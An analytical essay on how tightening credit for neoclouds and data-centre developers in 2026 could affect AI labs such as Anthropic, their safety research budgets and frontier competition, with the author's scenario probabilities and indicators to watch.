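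An AI bust would probably differ from the telecoms bust most in its aftermath. Fiber lasts for decades and AI chips do not, so a glut of chips would end sooner and leave less for later companies to use. For a year or two, universities and nonprofits might be able to rent computing cheaply and hire safety researchers whom the labs had dismissed, if they could find the money. New developers with less interest in safety could also rent the chips cheaply.

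## How a credit contraction reaches an AI lab

Lenders began to pull back from some AI companies in the second half of 2026. By early December, neoclouds and data-centre developers were paying far more to borrow than in June, and one of Anthropic's suppliers had missed a deadline in its contract. Anthropic itself had just raised a huge sum from shareholders. Weak suppliers can therefore lose credit while a lab still has plenty of money, and the damage to the lab depends on the steps that link the suppliers' loss of credit to the lab.

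### How the market tightened

In early June, borrowing was still getting cheaper. The developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to pay for a data centre that CoreWeave would use, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). The rate had been 10% the previous November.

Investors became choosier over the summer. From July to the start of October, all four new junk bonds for data centres sold below face value. Dong reports, using Morgan Stanley's figures, that only three of the previous ten had done so. CleanSpark's bonds sold for 98.5 cents on the dollar, even though Meta would be the company's tenant.

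On 24 September, Reuters reported that Oracle had issued a force majeure notice for a data centre project in New Mexico. *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), which carries the report, cites a source who said Oracle could not end the lease and had to cover the project's debt costs. Oracle was trying to pay the lower, construction-stage rent for longer. Blue Owl, which owns the developer, earns 9% on its $3 billion of equity during construction and expects about 11% afterwards, so a year's delay would postpone only about $60 million of its income. The notice still worried lenders because it showed that a large customer might look for ways to pay later.

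AI companies sold about $23 billion of bonds worldwide in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis summarised by Gao Zhimou in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. They sold none in the American market for highly rated bonds. Morgan Stanley called this a pause and expected sales to recover by the end of the year. Companies had already borrowed $466 billion in nine months, more than twice the total for 2025, and permits and power were hard to get for many data centres. Rising interest rates were also forcing developers to renegotiate their deals.

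The pause lasted longer for weak borrowers. On 25 October, *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) described the junk-bond market as on hold until after the American midterm elections. Instead of selling bonds, Nebius, a neocloud, borrowed from Citi for 364 days. Such a short loan keeps construction going, but Nebius must replace it within a year at whatever rate lenders then charge.

The clearest warning was the rise in the yield on CoreWeave's bonds. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that they yielded 9.675% when the company sold them in June. On 14 October the yield passed 15% and CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5%. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no obvious trigger, though a high inflation figure had pushed up government bond yields that morning. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's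 chief executive, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company.

*What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that the yield was above 16% by 6 November. At that yield, a bond that pays 9.625% a year until July 2032 sells for about 77 cents on the dollar. Investors who bought it in June bear that loss, while CoreWeave keeps paying the original interest. The higher yield affects CoreWeave when it borrows again. Each $1 billion borrowed at 15% costs $53 million a year more than it would have in June, and CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June.

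Lenders can insure against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap. In late October the price of this insurance reached a record for Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The article draws on interviews with more than 30 bankers, investors and others who arrange data-centre finance, all of whom said that raising money had become harder within months. Some lenders were also reaching limits on how much they could lend, whatever the interest rate. A bank often sells or insures part of a loan so that it can make the next one. An executive at a large European bank said that selling or insuring part of a loan could now take five months, and that some insurers could not take on any more data-centre risk.

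In mid-November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", according to the analyst Nick Patience. Nvidia's commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and was running its capacity.

Companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, Schmedders notes. AI shares rallied at the end of the month, but the rally did not reduce these companies' debts. On 2 December, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) described neoclouds as growing at a record pace but still burning cash.

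### When a supplier cannot borrow

Suppose a developer spends 100 on a data centre and borrows 80 of it. The data centre earns 12 a year after running costs and wear.

| Interest rate | Yearly interest | Left for the owners | Return on the owners' 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5.6 | 6.4 | 32% |
| 11% | 8.8 | 3.2 | 16% |
| 15% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Applied Digital paid the highest of these rates in June, and CoreWeave's bonds yielded close to the lowest in October. In between, banks had to offer investors more than 11% on a $5 billion loan to Volta, another neocloud. Few owners would accept the risks of construction for a 16% return, and none would build for no return. The developer might postpone the project, look for a stronger partner or ask the customer to pay more.

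Higher interest rates first reduce planned computing capacity that has not yet been financed. Chips that are already running stay on, because a developer with a fixed-rate loan pays the same interest as before. A lab might not notice the loss for a year or two, when a data centre it was counting on fails to open.

Anthropic agreed in August to pay Lambda about $35 billion for capacity in Texas, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). By 10 November, Lambda had missed a deadline and Anthropic had the right to cancel, though it told investors that it did not currently intend to. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) describes this as a deadline for building the data centre, and Patience as one for a lease. A lease deadline is more likely, because the contract was only ten weeks old. No public evidence links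 the delay to tight credit, and Lambda may simply have been slow to agree terms with its landlord.

Nscale, a British neocloud, depends more clearly on raising new money. Anthropic agreed in August to spend $45 billion over six years at Nscale's campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Nscale planned to list its shares in New York within weeks, but by late October the listing had run into trouble. Patience wrote in November that up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's deal depended on financing that Nscale had not yet found.

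Despite these suppliers' problems, Anthropic was discussing a second deal with Nscale in October, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). A lab that is short of computing capacity may see little harm in signing with a weak supplier if it pays only for what is delivered. But it will be harmed later if it has planned its products around capacity that never arrives.

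### Why a lab's exit rights worry its suppliers' lenders

Anthropic's payments to Nscale depend on delivery and on the service being available. If Nscale fails to build the campus, Anthropic does not pay, and Nscale's lenders are left with a half-finished site that earns no rent.

A hedge fund told 金融界 that it had turned down a data-centre deal because the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen similar deals with a limit of 180 days. Delays of that length are common in large construction projects, so a lender could lose the tenant just because the power connection was late.

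A lab's right to leave a contract when a data centre is late makes its supplier's loans more expensive, and a supplier that cannot get a loan is more likely to deliver late. Under its lease in New Mexico, Oracle cannot leave even if the data centre opens late, which reduces the lenders' risk but leaves Oracle with the cost of a delay. A lab could make a neocloud's project easier to finance by giving up its right to leave, but it would then owe rent for capacity it might not be able to use.

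### What late capacity would cost Anthropic

The Nscale contract averages $7.5 billion a year. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter, and at that ratio $7.5 billion of capacity would support about $12.9 billion of sales. If a year of that capacity never arrived, Anthropic would save the $7.5 billion but lose those sales, leaving it $5.4 billion worse off if its other costs stayed the same. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 72% more for replacement capacity rather than go without. The ratio is only a rough guide, since much of Anthropic's computing goes to research and brings in no revenue that year.

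Anthropic already has too little capacity. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using its Claude models said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Late deliveries would worsen this shortage, and some customers would probably switch to a rival.

A lab in this position usually turns to the hyperscalers. In the month or so before 10 November, Anthropic committed roughly $10 billion more to Microsoft and Google, for use until 2033. It has not said whether this was insurance against delays at smaller suppliers. Patience points out that relying on hyperscalers gives them considerable influence over Anthropic's costs. Google is also a direct competitor, so a credit contraction that ruined the neoclouds could leave an independent lab more dependent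 on its rivals, even if it never ran short of money.

Slower growth could also make the next fundraising harder. Investors valued Anthropic in November at about 22 times its annualized revenue. If they cut its value by the same multiple of the $12.9 billion in lost sales, the company would be worth about $285 billion less, a fall of 19%. To raise $26 billion, it would then have to sell 2.1% of its shares instead of 1.7%. That difference would do Anthropic little harm. A lab that needed the money to pay next quarter's bills would be in much more danger, because investors who knew it was desperate could demand a far lower price or refuse to buy.

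A lab's financial problems can also affect its suppliers. CoreWeave's shares and bonds sold off around the same time as the confusion over OpenAI's revenue forecasts. A neocloud's ability to repay its lenders depends on what the labs will be able to pay, so doubts about one lab can raise borrowing costs for companies that supply several.

### What protected Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares in the same weeks that CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15% or more. Only shareholders stood to gain if a lab grew, so they had more reason than bond investors to accept the risk. Shareholders could also choose between suppliers and labs, and in November many preferred Anthropic.

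With about $250 billion of cash and investments, Anthropic could replace several failed suppliers at once. Lambda and Nscale together account for less than 9% of its $900.9 billion of commitments. Anthropic could also pay a struggling supplier in advance to keep construction going, although it would then be lending to a company that banks had turned away.

It also helped that lenders had promised most of the money for Anthropic's suppliers before the market tightened, since a developer can keep drawing on an agreed loan as long as it meets the conditions. Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' computing, partly because investors had committed nearly $50 billion to those suppliers, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. Epoch AI also expected each successful deal to make later ones larger and cheaper. By October investors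 were demanding more for new deals, so that prediction looks too optimistic for the weaker suppliers, though it may still hold for those with strong guarantors.

Those guarantors are the least certain of Anthropic's protections. Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds and has become "something of a central bank" for them, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. But a central bank lends to sound banks in a panic, when nobody else will, while Nvidia's new conditions require a neocloud to find its own financing first. That protects Nvidia's shareholders but leaves lenders with the risk during construction, when many projects fail. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many young cloud companies Nvidia and the market could support. Elon Musk has warned that hundreds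 might fail.

Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, sees another limit. Each new deal backed by Nvidia, Broadcom or Google exposes investors to the same few companies, and at some point they will not want more of that exposure, even if they are happy to rely on those companies' promises. The cost of insuring Broadcom's debt rose sharply in October, to a level more typical of junk-rated borrowers. The chip debt that Broadcom backs for Anthropic is already in place, so the rise does not threaten it directly, but Broadcom's promise may be worth less to lenders in the next deal.

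### Repricing or a credit crunch?

In a repricing, lenders decide that some borrowers are riskier than they thought and charge them more. In a general credit crunch, even sound companies cannot borrow, because lenders are short of money or afraid to lend it. An AI lab with plenty of cash could get through a repricing of loans to neoclouds. A general crunch would be worse, since the lab's customers would cut their own budgets and the hyperscalers might have less capacity to offer.

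| Borrower | Cost of borrowing earlier | Cost in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (bond due in 2032) | 9.7% in June | 15–16% |
| Top-rated data-centre bonds | Under 5% in early 2026 | Nearly 7% |
| Highly rated technology companies | About 4.6% a year before | About 6% |

Much of the increase in strong companies' borrowing costs came from higher government bond yields, which set the base for everyone's borrowing costs. The ten-year US government yield briefly passed 5.30% on 14 October. Dong reports that the extra yield investors want for holding hyperscalers' bonds had risen by only about 0.25 percentage points during 2026, compared with 0.04 points for highly rated companies in general. CoreWeave's increase was far too large for government yields to explain.

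Companies outside AI could still borrow easily. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), another Reuters report, described how by late September investors wanted generous terms to buy AI companies' bonds but competed for bonds from drug companies and insurers. Even Alphabet had to offer a large concession in August, while spreads outside AI were near historic lows. Fund managers said they did not expect hyperscalers to default, but they were worried about how much more the companies would borrow. Goldman Sachs expected $420 billion of new debt in 2027.

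*AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a month later, American corporate bond sales passed the record set during the pandemic. Large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone. Despite its warnings, Citadel Securities did not predict a credit crunch.

The evidence therefore fits a repricing of weak AI borrowers. By late October, this had become a credit contraction for some neoclouds and developers. Few could sell junk bonds at interest rates they could afford, and some banks and insurers had stopped adding to their exposure. There were also early signs of wider strain. The average yield on all junk-rated debt reached an 18-month high of 8.41% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was still roughly half the yield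 on CoreWeave's bonds.

### What officials say about contagion

The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that AI debt is tying parts of the financial system together, according to Schmedders. If confidence in AI faltered, several kinds of investment could lose value at once, and investors might withdraw from new projects. Schmedders adds that this could happen without anyone defaulting. If Meta or Microsoft planned to spend less, investors might mark down the bonds of every data centre that relied on that company, and lenders might refuse to refinance the next data centre.

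Lenders can retreat quickly. Funds run by Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data centre in 2025 and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026. By late October, Pimco had sold about half of each holding at a profit. Other investors were willing to buy, so the market was still working. If several large holders tried to sell at once, they would have to accept much lower prices. That would raise the yields on the existing bonds, and anyone raising money for a new data centre would have to match them.

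The Bank of England had raised similar concerns in its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025. The report cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in AI share prices could then cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders. Events in 2026 have so far partly matched that warning. Lenders have marked down AI debt heavily, but few large borrowers have failed to pay.

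Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, said in September that technology companies' huge bond sales were crowding out other borrowing and helping to push up government bond yields. If he is right, heavy AI borrowing makes credit more expensive for everyone, including the data-centre developers who can least afford it.

### Would a government rescue AI companies?

The idea of government support became controversial in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal guarantee could make AI chips easier to finance. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But in late October OpenAI had asked the government to extend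 a chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because if one frontier lab failed, others would take its place.

Such a refusal is easy when no lab is failing. If a large lab collapsed during a market panic, the government might fear for the wider economy, its own use of the lab's models or its lead over China. Lenders know this, and they may charge less interest today because they expect the government to help later. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when they expect someone else to bear the loss.

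Suppose a neocloud has a 10% chance of defaulting over the next year, and its lenders would then recover 40 of every 100 they lent. If they could earn 5% safely elsewhere, they would have to charge the neocloud 12.2% to do as well on average. If they thought there was an even chance that the government would repay them in full after a default, even though it had made no promise to, they would need to charge only 8.4%. A neocloud that expected to earn 10% on the borrowed money would turn down the first loan and accept the second. Taxpayers would lose an average of 3.4 for every 100 lent.

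If lenders expect a government rescue, they might offer the largest labs and their suppliers better terms than small ones, because a government is more likely to save a lab that many businesses and agencies depend on. That would give every lab another reason to grow quickly. Expecting a rescue would also give lenders less reason to care whether a lab was being careful, much as Broadcom's backstop already does for the senior lenders on Anthropic's chips.

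A government could limit the moral hazard by rescuing the service but not the investors. It could lend a failed company enough to keep its data centres running and its models secure, while letting shareholders and existing lenders take their losses, as WorldCom's did when its network stayed open through bankruptcy. Lenders who expected that kind of rescue would still have to charge for the risk of default.

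## Forecasts for safety budgets and competition

Credit for AI could develop in several ways by the end of 2028, each of which would affect safety work differently. The probabilities in the table and all the forecasts that follow are the author's judgement.

| Condition | What it would involve | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dear credit for weak borrowers only | Neoclouds and small developers pay far more than hyperscalers, but few large ones fail | 40–60% |
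| Neocloud failures and cheap computing | Several large neoclouds default or sell themselves in distress, and chip rents fall by at least half | 15–25% |
| Tight credit for everyone | For six months or more, hyperscalers cut investment and at least one frontier lab cannot raise money on terms it would accept | 15–25% |
| Easy credit again | Even weak neoclouds can borrow cheaply | 5–15% |

Expensive credit for weak borrowers is the most likely outcome because they already face it. Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that CoreWeave's debt lost value again in late October, but that analysts thought heavily indebted neoclouds had other ways to raise money.

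The 15.5% yield on CoreWeave's bonds gives a rough idea of how likely neocloud failures are. If lenders could earn 5% safely and would recover 40% of their money after a default, that yield implies a 14% chance of default each year, or about 26% over two years. The true chance is probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for taking risk. One default would not halve chip rents, and computing was still scarce in late November. Nvidia's B200 chip rented for $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, and rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

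The chance of a crash in AI shares gives a loose upper limit on the chance of tight credit. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, calculated from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year. If the odds were the same the following year, the chance of such a fall in at least one of the two years would be about 28%. But a crash in shares doesn't necessarily stop labs from raising money, since Nvidia fell 60% in 2022 and AI investment still took off soon afterwards.

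### Would a bust slow AI down?

In most published forecasts, a bust delays AI but does not stop it. Todd thought that if AI share prices halved, transformative AI might be delayed by a couple of years. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a forum post, argued that a shortage of money might slow the labs but would not change their goal.

In *Bubble Politics*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Leicht expected less delay because companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. One reader of Todd's newsletter had worried that lower investment would produce weaker models, which would deter investors further. They became less worried after realising that past spending had already determined much of the near-term growth in computing.

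That argument is weaker for computing capacity that a lab has ordered but its supplier has not financed, which includes most of Anthropic's deal with Nscale. Leicht's prediction that the leading labs would suffer less than other AI investments has been more accurate, because Anthropic raised a record sum while CoreWeave's bonds slumped.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to measure the delay. They used the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months, while computing for research and training also grew at a steady rate. They assumed that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing, which leads to a simple rule:

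growth rate of task length = *c* × growth rate of research computing

Here *c* is a constant. If computing grew half as fast, the doubling time would be 14 months, and task length would grow about threefold over two years instead of elevenfold. When the researchers applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they projected that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

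Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, roughly fit the rule's assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete rises steadily with computing power, but two families are a small sample. The rule also leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, so a credit contraction might slow progress by less than it implies.

*If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* points out that a fall in share prices can also change forecasts without slowing anything. The fall may show that investors have learned something discouraging about the technology. The failure of a neocloud that borrowed too much would show very little about the technology.

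Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that investors, unsure of their returns, would expand in modest steps, and that larger projects would take longer to build. AI companies' borrowing instead more than doubled in 2026. But shortages of power and permits delayed some data centres, so the prediction about construction times looks more accurate than the one about investment.

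### Would a bust make AI safer?

Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, saw a crash as an opportunity for campaigners to win restrictions, because labs would be short of money and distracted, and the public would be angry at the waste. But Remmelt also expected people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI, and wanted to fund a movement outside the AI safety community.

Todd and Leicht were more worried about the ridicule. Both thought people who had warned about rapid progress would lose credibility and that safety laws would become harder to pass. Leicht also feared that populist politicians would use a crash to dismiss serious claims about AI, and advised advocates to keep quiet until the debate recovered.

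Events in 2026 provide a partial test. AI suppliers' shares fell sharply between June and mid-November, but in the same months OpenAI paused some research and Amodei called for a slowdown. People kept worrying about AI despite the falling share prices, probably because the models kept improving and causing security incidents. A bust that followed a technical disappointment might well have the effect Todd and Leicht feared.

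Todd also warned that many safety donors own AI shares, so their wealth would fall in a crash. A reader, Greg Colbourn, objected that such donors have a conflict of interest and should sell. Todd replied that AI shares would be worth most if AI advanced very quickly, which is when safety donations would be most useful, so donors who sold could end up with 90% less money in that case. This is a good reason to keep some shares, but keeping them doesn't help a research group that has to pay salaries during a crash.

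One reply to *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggested that researchers who lost their jobs at labs could move into safety work. They would need funding, though, at a time when donors had less to give.

Cheap computing is a further danger. In the discussion of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Vladimir Nesov argued that labs can cut training and research quickly, while cloud companies need years of business to recover what they have spent. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt the cloud companies and make computing cheap. Remmelt worried that the remaining researchers could use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Take-or-pay contracts have since weakened Nesov's point about the labs, because labs that cut back would still owe most of the bill.

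Remmelt's forecasts of when a crash would happen have failed so far. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (2025), Remmelt offered in April to bet on a crash within a year, which did not come. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt gave a crash by the end of 2026 about a 25% chance, and an opponent named Marcus gave it 4%. For Remmelt to win the bet, at least two of three companies had to do very badly. Anthropic's revenue had to be less than $400 million in a year, but it earned 42 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had to be less than $8.5 billion in a quarter, but Wang and Chen report that it was $75.2 billion in one quarter that year. These tests would only have detected a collapse in demand, so dozens of neoclouds could have gone bankrupt without Remmelt winning.

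### A 30% cut in research computing

Suppose a lab has 100 units of research computing and uses 6 of them for safety, the share Anthropic reported for a week in July. It then cuts the total to 70. It could cut safety in proportion, protect it at its old level, or cut it first. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research follows the square root of its computing, which gives these results:

| | Before | In proportion | Protected | Cut first |
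|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety computing | 6 | 4.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Safety's share | 6% | 6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Capability computing | 94 | 65.8 | 64 | 70 |
| Months to make a year's former progress | 12 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| Safety computing used in that time | 6 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Safety learning in that time (before = 100) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 58 |

A lab that protects safety research needs only about 20 more days to make the same progress as one that eliminates it. The smaller budget slows capability research in every case, so a lab that protects its safety team has more time to study each new model.

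A proportional cut is harder to judge. Safety computing falls by 30% while progress slows by only 16%, so the lab uses 16% less safety computing for each step in capability. But the last row uses Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and applies the square-root rule to the rest. If that is right, the extra time more than makes up for the lost computing. A lab that wanted to be sure safety kept up with capability could cut safety computing by at most 17%, to 5 units.

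The example leaves out staff, who may matter more than chips. If the lab preserved the computing power set aside for safety research but laid off half its safety researchers, the rest might not be able to use it all.

A lab with fixed contracts would probably make such a cut by reassigning the chips to paying customers. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing as one pool that it can move between research and customers. In a deep slump, the chips might have no buyer, so safety researchers could keep using them.

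### Forecasts under each condition

The table gives the chance of each outcome by the end of 2028. It covers five large American labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Changes in spending and funding are measured from 2026 to 2028, after inflation.

| Outcome | Dear credit for weak borrowers only | Neocloud failures and cheap computing | Tight credit for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
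| AI capability improves more slowly in 2028 than in 2026 | 20–35% | 15–30% | 50–70% |
| At least one of the five labs stops competing at the frontier | 20–35% | 25–40% | 45–65% |
| The labs' total safety spending falls | 5–10% | 5–15% | 35–50% |
| Safety takes a larger share of research computing | 45–65% | 40–60% | 45–65% |
| Outside funding for safety research falls | 15–25% | 20–35% | 55–75% |
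| A lab chooses to stop its main training for three months or more | 20–35% | 15–25% | 10–25% |

The midpoints of the ranges imply about a 15% chance overall that the labs spend less on safety in 2028 than in 2026. More than half of that chance comes from the condition where credit is tight for everyone, even though it is one of the less likely conditions.

**If borrowing becomes expensive only for weak borrowers**, the strongest labs would hardly slow down, because they could buy computing from hyperscalers when a neocloud failed to deliver. A lab with less cash and no rich parent company might merge or drop out. Safety spending would almost certainly rise with the labs' budgets. If a lab's research computing doubled by 2028, safety's share of it would have to fall from 6% to below 3% for safety computing to shrink.

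The share of labs' spending that goes to safety could rise or fall. Incidents and new laws push it up, while a chip shortage makes safety experiments compete with paying customers for chips. Outside funding for safety would probably grow as long as AI stocks held their value.

Long pauses are most likely under this condition because the labs still have cash. In October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing training by the end of that month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). Traders took the idea seriously, but a three-month pause would be much longer than any voluntary pause so far.

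Late data centres would probably harm safety slightly more than they help it, because they would make chips scarcer for safety teams without slowing the race much.

**Neocloud failures and cheap computing.** At $9.52 an hour per chip, $1 billion rents about 12,000 B200 chips for a year, and at half that price it would rent about 24,000. Developers just behind the frontier would gain most, because the leading labs have already committed to pay for much of their computing at older prices.

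Anthropic spends about $58 of every $100 of revenue on computing. A newcomer that rented equally good chips at half the price would spend $29. If its model were as good as Anthropic's, it could charge $71 for the same service and make the same profit. Buyers of bankrupt telecoms networks had a similar advantage. Anthropic would lose less if it could leave some of its computing contracts early.

The number of developers within a year of the best model would therefore probably be higher in 2028 than in 2026 (a 50–70% chance), even if one of the five large labs dropped out. A smaller lead would make pauses less likely, since Anthropic does not promise to delay a dangerous model when a careless rival is close behind. The leading labs could still afford to spend more on safety, but falling prices would make it harder to maintain the share that goes to research with no commercial use.

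Universities and nonprofits could also rent cheap chips, but their budgets are much smaller than those of commercial developers. There is a 60–75% chance that the harm would outweigh the benefit, because more developers could build dangerous models and nothing would slow the leading labs.

The glut would be temporary. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* estimates that an AI data centre is useful for perhaps three to five years. It also suggests that companies with enough money could buy computing power at a small fraction of its cost and speed up their research, so a rich lab such as Google DeepMind might also gain.

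If credit tightened for everyone, hyperscalers would order fewer chips, but chips already on order would keep arriving for a year or two. A contraction that began in 2027 would probably slow AI progress by the end of 2028, while one that began in mid-2028 would have most of its effect after that.

Some labs would merge or find a buyer. One person replying to Remmelt suggested that if OpenAI failed, Microsoft might absorb it, and another that rich backers could keep labs going. Both seem plausible, but in this scenario the backers would be short of money too. Google DeepMind would be the most likely to survive, and Anthropic's cash should last well beyond 2028 unless it signs many more contracts.

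Safety spending would be at risk. Labs could spend less on safety in total even as its share of research computing rose, as happened with research at Lucent. Tax revenue and donors' wealth would probably fall together, so governments and donors could not make up the difference.

A lab that cut training to save money would not count as choosing to pause. Each further month of delay would use up cash it could not easily replace, but its rivals would also be slower, so it would lose less ground by waiting. A lab close to running out of money would have more reason to release a model early, and there is a 20–40% chance that at least one frontier lab would do so before finishing safety checks it had promised, mainly to bring in revenue or impress investors.

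Even so, there is a 55–70% chance that the slowdown would do more good than the cuts would do harm through 2028. It would affect most labs at once, which no lab can achieve by pausing alone, and safety research could shrink somewhat and still keep up with AI development. The harm could be greater afterwards, because if lending recovered in 2029, the labs could buy chips sooner than they could replace the safety researchers they had lost.

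The benefit would also be smaller if the slowdown mainly affected American labs. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted that a bust would help China in the long run, partly because funders were turning to cheaper open-source models. American labs that saw their lead disappearing would have more reason to hurry once they could borrow again.

### What would change these forecasts

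| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bonds | Above 16% (6 November) | Under 10% for three months makes easy credit likelier; over 25%, or a missed payment, makes neocloud failures likelier |
| Rent of a B200 chip | $9.52 an hour (28 November) | Under $5 for three months means cheap computing has arrived |
| Extra yield on hyperscalers' bonds over government debt | Up about 0.25 points during 2026 | A rise of more than 1 point in six months makes tight credit for everyone likelier |
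| Monthly spending on AI models | Up 8% in November | Three monthly falls in a row would raise the chance of cuts at labs |
| Anthropic's cash relative to the next year's commitments | 3.5 times | Under 1 would raise the chance of safety cuts and hurried releases |
| Anthropic's safety research computing | 6% of research computing (one week in July) | A fall in the total amount of more than 17% in a year, even if the share rose, would raise the chance that safety spending falls |
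| Longest voluntary pause at a lab | Six weeks, on one training run | Three months of all frontier training, with bills unchanged, would suggest that payments matter less than expected |

Customers' use of AI and the labs' income can move very differently. Paid use grew by 79% between October and November 2026, but the average price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, compared with 40% the month before (EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026)). Part of the price fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models. Chip rents rose over the same period, which squeezes any lab that buys computing on short contracts. If prices fell by 39% again, spending would shrink unless use grew by at least 64%.
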